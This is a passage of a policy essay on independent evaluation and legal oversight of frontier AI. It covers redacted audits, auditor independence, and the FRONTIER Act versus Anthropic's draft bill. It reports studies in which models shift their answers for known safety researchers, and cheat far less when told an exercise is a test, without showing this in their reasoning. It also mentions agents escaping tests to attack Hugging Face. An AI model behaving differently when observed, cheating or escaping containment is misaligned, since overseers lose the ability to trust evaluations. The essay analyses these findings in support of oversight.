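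Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

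Edwards had predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's reason is commercial, but it is also plausible as a safety reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI would speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. A company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most. The Office of Technology Assessment faced a similar problem in 1988, when the Pentagon kept three chapters on missile defence from the public.

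Courts handle secret evidence by letting a judge see it and decide what the other side may see. An AI company such as Anthropic could similarly let a second evaluator, or a government institute, read the unredacted report and rule on disputed redactions. The company's competitors would learn nothing more, and the company would no longer make the final decision about what is too sensitive to publish.

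### Models that recognise the examiner

All of this assumes that an evaluator sees the same behaviour as other people would. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested that assumption in *User awareness in frontier models* by giving Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were 70 well-known AI figures (many of them safety researchers), 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models learned who the user was supposed to be from an e-mail address and a short file of notes, the sort of information programming assistants often receive anyway.

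The tasks were unrelated to the user. A model had to rate its confidence that it would stick to a choice in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard question, grade an answer out of ten, or respond to a request that might be harmful. The researchers compared each identity's results with the average for ordinary people.

On average the differences were small. With famous AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would stick to its choice and 1.5 points less confident about hard questions, and it graded 0.11 points lower. Some individuals produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its choices and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to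 do so. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had one of the two largest overall effects.

The pattern extended beyond Claude. The team compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to her. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

A shift of one or two points would not overturn a verdict on a model, and the experiment mostly measured what models reported about themselves, which is different from catching one in sabotage. The trend in the models' written reasoning is more troubling. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning records, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their answers still shifted. An evaluator therefore can't find the problem by reading the reasoning. Running each test under several identities and comparing the results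 would help, at little expense. This check is especially important for evaluators inside a company, because invented users with AI companies' e-mail addresses also produced shifts, though smaller ones.

A model that recognises a test could mislead any judge far more than one that recognises a name. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's newest public model an exercise that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the exercise measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rates were 57% and 53%. These results came from a couple of days' work on a single exercise, and peralice called them very tentative. If the difference is typical, a judge who relied on obvious tests would see cheating at about a fifth of the rate that occurs elsewhere.

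cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share had been 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published little about how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed as a result. An outside evaluator could reasonably ask for that information first.

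Government testers have the same difficulty. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and they also had to examine whether the models could tell the test from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

Chiodo would sample what models do when they have no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this reveals new problems only after they have started. Both methods seem necessary. But the records of real use belong to the companies, so an outsider can sample them only if a company permits it or a law requires it. This is a good argument for Amodei's plan, which would put evaluators where the records are.

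### Claims too vague to check

Cotra (2026) thinks talk of verification is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. In February, for example, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by one model to be "very low but not negligible", and it is hard to name an observation that would contradict that judgement. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

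She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the danger, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies would then learn from each other's methods, which they find socially and legally awkward to share in private, and scientists who gain little from faster AI could join the argument about standards.

Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. When an evaluator inspects a company and announces only that its practices are adequate, outsiders can't tell whether the inspection was any good. Publishing the evidence and reasoning would make carelessness or favouritism much easier to spot. Parnas's essays on missile defence were easier for outsiders to check than the Eastport panel's simulations for the same reason. Publication also partly answers Gyges, because an evaluator's friendships matter less when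 strangers can check the work.

Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, but she works for METR and was recommending more of what it does. Her connection to METR doesn't make her wrong about the claims, which anyone can read. She also admits that her own example, METR's Hugging Face investigation, falls short because METR did not publish its code or the instructions it gave its AI analysts. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

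Six weeks later, Anthropic's redactions showed how much of the evidence a company can withhold, which limits what her proposal can achieve. Publishing evidence also can't help with questions that a company has ruled out of scope, or let anyone repeat an experiment on a model whose developer doesn't allow access. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or give anyone the power to act on the evidence.

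If developers bear the burden of proof, a claim too vague to test should count against the developer that made it, and an evaluator who gathers the missing evidence is doing part of the developer's job. Cotra wants companies to produce much more evidence themselves, but an evaluator who depends on their goodwill is in a weak position to insist on it.

### Who can dismiss the judge

Evaluators, auditors and officials could all read the same transcripts, but they would not be equally free to report what they found, and their reports would not have the same consequences.

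| Judge | Appointed by | Can be dismissed by | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | the company | the company, by ending access | METR publishes, the company decides |
| Auditor under the White House accord | the company | the company | no legal penalty |
| Industry standards body | its members | its members | whatever the members agreed |
| British and American government testers | the government | the government | advice, sometimes publication |
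| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | the European Parliament | orders, limits on sales, fines |

Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, but after such a public promise it would have to explain why. The embarrassment this would cause is currently most of METR's protection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop the company from dismissing its evaluator, if it were written to do so.

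The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors whom the companies hire. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The commitments, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, cover internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that legislation might follow.

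According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before it is settled what the auditor should check. Illinois will make annual audits compulsory from 2028, but a compulsory audit can still favour the company being audited.

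An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an alternative to letting the audited party pick and pay the auditor. Factories there used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors paid from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the limit. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because two competent inspectors can agree on a pollution reading, while METR and Anthropic could examine the same models and disagree about whether the models had crossed a threshold.

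In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body for AI. Rivals have some reason to police one another, since a disaster at one company would damage them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created a joint inspectorate for that reason, and a poor rating from it can raise a plant's insurance premium. But a company that dislikes a voluntary body's findings can leave, so a voluntary AI standards body would have the least power over the companies that most needed oversight. American stockbrokers also pay for their own regulator, but federal law requires most of them to belong to it, and it can expel them from the business.

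Government testers do not depend on the companies for their salaries, and their reports can contradict a company's account. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about why newer models behaved better. But the British institute relies on companies to share unreleased models and cannot block a release. Ministers can also redirect testers whose work they dislike or no longer value. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names and moved the institutes closer to national security.

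The European Commission has the strongest position of the five. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). No company can dismiss it. The European Parliament can remove it, but only as a whole, and the EU's courts can overturn its decisions.

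The EU's powers under its AI Act may not cover the cases that caused the most alarm. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which the companies' agents escaped. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

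## Who must prove what in two federal bills of 2026

In 2026 the US government had no legal power designed to stop a dangerous AI model. Officials relied on powers written for other purposes. LawAI, a research group on AI law, called this approach potentially questionable and said it gave the affected company no due process.

Two proposals would change that. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a confidential draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the draft was genuine.

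Both proposals put the burden of proof on the government. They differ mainly on whether a model stays in use while the government tries to meet that burden, and on who checks the evaluators.

### Petition first or suspend first

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The levels of harm match those in California's SB 53.

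According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce Department officials would have to ask a federal court for an order suspending a model and argue for it themselves. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators who had tested the model, so even if an evaluator had reported a grave danger, Commerce would have to prove the danger from the beginning.

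The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any hearing to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger left no time for this. Once the order was issued, the company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

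| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Commerce, before it can block a model | Commerce, but it can suspend a model before the hearing |
| Standard of proof | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the set levels of harm; no probability given | A "foreseeable and material" risk above the same levels, "present or impending"; no probability given |
| Default | The model stays in use until a court blocks it | The model stays in use until the Secretary acts, then stays suspended during the dispute |
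| Judge | A federal court | The Secretary, then a hearing and the federal courts |
| Licensing of evaluators | They register with Commerce and certify themselves | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence |
| Payment of evaluators | The developer may pay, if payment doesn't depend on the result | The developer hires them; unclear for licensed evaluators, because Commerce would write the conflict-of-interest rules |

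The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a clearer payment rule for another group of auditors. Every large developer would need a yearly check that it was following its own safety framework, and could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that smaller companies would only have to show that they followed a framework they had chosen.

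A licensed evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards and the evaluator had not reported the problem. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the one in ordinary civil cases.

### A model with a 5% chance of catastrophe

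Suppose a company wants to release a model, and its evaluators think there is a 5% chance that within a year it will help somebody make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. They know of no plot and have no sign that an attack is near. By the threshold formula, blocking the model is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as losing the model's benefits.

Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release the AI system. The evaluators would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment, but only if they found an imminent risk. If they found none, Commerce would have to learn of the danger some other way, go to court, and persuade a judge that it was imminent, with no evidence that it was. The reported wording doesn't make clear how near a danger must be to count as imminent, or whether a 5% chance makes it "foreseeable".

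The company could release the model under the FRONTIER Act too, since nobody has to approve a release beforehand. It would have to publish its risk assessment results by the release date, but could redact them. If the company was very large, its licensed evaluator would also have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

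This is nearly the threshold formula written into law. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass if the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, because the expected cost is $5 billion. It would fail if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, because the expected cost is then $50 billion. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, so an evaluator might weigh a company's profits against the lives of people who never used the model.

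If the model failed, the evaluator would report this to Commerce and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. It is unclear whether the company would have to make the corrections, because the bill would require Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules don't exist yet.

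It is also unclear whether the Secretary could use the emergency power. Nothing in the example is imminent in the everyday sense, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that a 5% chance of disaster over the coming year qualifies because the risk exists today. The company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, since it would cover every existing risk, and that 5% isn't "material" anyway. I wouldn't predict which side would win, but only the FRONTIER Act gives the government a serious argument.

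Imminence is a poor test for this kind of danger. If the 5% is spread evenly over the year, it comes to about 0.4% a month and 0.1% a week, so no week would look more alarming than the one before until the week of the attack.

### The objections to Anthropic's draft

AI safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He credited it with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules later.

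Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The factories in Gujarat that picked their own pollution auditors got roughly such audits. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer could still look for a lenient evaluator among the licensed ones, though that evaluator would risk losing its licence.

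Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would direct the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public (B in the threshold formula), but not the harm of leaving the model in use (L). A judge who had just found an imminent risk to 50 lives would be very unlikely to ignore that risk, but a company's lawyers would certainly point out that Congress had left it out. Calvin also objected that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

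Some of these complaints also apply to the FRONTIER Act. It would override much of the same state legislation, including SB 53, and its emergency orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In return, the Act would give the country a regulator that can write and update rules. It would also define reportable incidents better than California does, since a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

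In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected most to the order of events. He argued that the government has to be able to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He added that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen. Commerce would therefore carry the whole burden of proof while the company held most of the evidence. The same situation led Judge Weeramantry to favour reversing the burden in the French nuclear case.

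### Why a government should have to prove its grounds

There is a good case for making officials justify pulling a product before they do it, because they can be wrong, or can use safety as a pretext for punishing a company that has annoyed them or for helping its rivals. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. The government had also suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

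Mowshowitz takes seriously the danger that officials will abuse their power, especially by making threats. An official who can suspend a model on their own authority might not need to issue an order, because a private warning could be enough to make the company obey. The company would then get no hearing, since there would be no order to challenge. Anthropic's draft protects companies better against such threats, because a threat to go to court is less frightening when the official might lose.

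American courts have long placed a heavy burden on a government that wants to stop a publication. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to prevent the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its burden. But although the burden was on the government throughout, temporary court orders had kept the newspaper from continuing the series for about two weeks while judges considered the case.

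The FRONTIER Act has a similar structure, except that an official, not a judge, would impose the temporary halt. The argument for making a government prove its grounds therefore does not by itself favor Anthropic's draft. A short suspension needs less proof than a long one. If a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost $5 billion and a catastrophe $1 trillion, suspension is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe during those 45 days exceeds about 0.5%. For the model in the example, the chance is about 0.6%, so suspending it would be only just worthwhile, and only if the suspension would remove the danger.

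The $5 billion figure could easily be too low. Mowshowitz thinks the government's first ad hoc intervention, against Claude Fable 5, permanently damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology. Customers who have lost access to a model once may not come back when a 45-day suspension ends. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would deal with an emergency without letting an official alone keep a company's model suspended for six weeks.

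### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. The draft, he said, translated those proposals, was shared with a few offices, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted.

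Cimino wanted a court to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as it can act quickly over workplace or chemical hazards. He thought this power was substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, and that even there a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency could suspend a model, and a law would need to make clear which is right.

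Cimino defended the levels of harm as the same ones California uses, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He conceded most on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. He called the wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

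On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text, that it was something less than a formal bill, and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He acknowledged mistakes in the process. But in October a company spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies".

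The June proposals were stricter. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the proposals. He argued that the models should undergo mandatory testing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that did not "meet high standards of safety". That comes close to putting the burden of proof on the developer. Evaluators would work for a government agency, or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Officials could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks", with protections against political favouritism.

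The court petition in the October draft is one way to provide those protections. But the essay doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why an unacceptable risk must also be imminent. The model with a 5% chance of catastrophe could well have failed Amodei's June test, but it would have passed under his company's draft. If he really had not read the draft, that is evidence against a plan to weaken his own proposals, but it doesn't help a congressional office that took the text as a faithful version of them.

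### Insiders who warn and insiders who write the rules

Congress needs help from people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for a few companies. This gives the companies influence even without corruption. When a congressional office asks a company for wording, later negotiations start from what the company supplies, and the company's lawyers will have thought hardest about the clauses that could hurt it.

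The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's proposals for specifying preemption far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Companies can also influence a bill by objecting to it. According to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, disagreements with Anthropic put a Senate deal on hold. The company had objected to giving Commerce ongoing power to block models, though it had also pushed for companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public.

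In September 2026 the Associated Press examined what companies gain by warning about AI. One possible gain is publicity, since a warning that a product could change the balance of power between nations also advertises the product. Another is that a company that raises the subject first can propose rules it already knows how to meet. The Next Web noted that Anthropic published its June framework while preparing to sell shares to the public, and thought the company was trying to set the terms of the debate.

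The rival explanation is that insiders warn because they see the evidence first. Anthropic knew what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security before any regulator did. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support an early version of the FRONTIER Act, which she was negotiating with Obernolte. Anthropic's warning therefore helped produce a bill stricter than the company's own draft, and a purely self-serving warning should not have that effect.

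Employees have interests that differ from their company's. Jacob Coxon gave up a salary when he resigned from Anthropic, and staff at AI companies organised a petition in July that was not a lobbying document approved by company lawyers. Commercial advantage therefore explains the resignation and the petition less well than it explains a draft bill. Neither is evidence of how large the danger is, since people who resign or sign petitions can be mistaken.

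The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic's staff may know better than anyone what their models can do, which makes their evidence about p valuable. But the company has an interest in how much Commerce should have to prove, and its draft favoured it at several points where its June proposals had been tougher. Anthropic probably believes its warnings and also protected itself when it wrote the details.

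Anthropic's later proposals would burden it more. In November, Amodei called for legislation that included embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, neither of which would obviously benefit a leading company commercially. Cimino had said in October that the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains them and gives a regulator the power to enforce them will be a better test of its motives than another essay.
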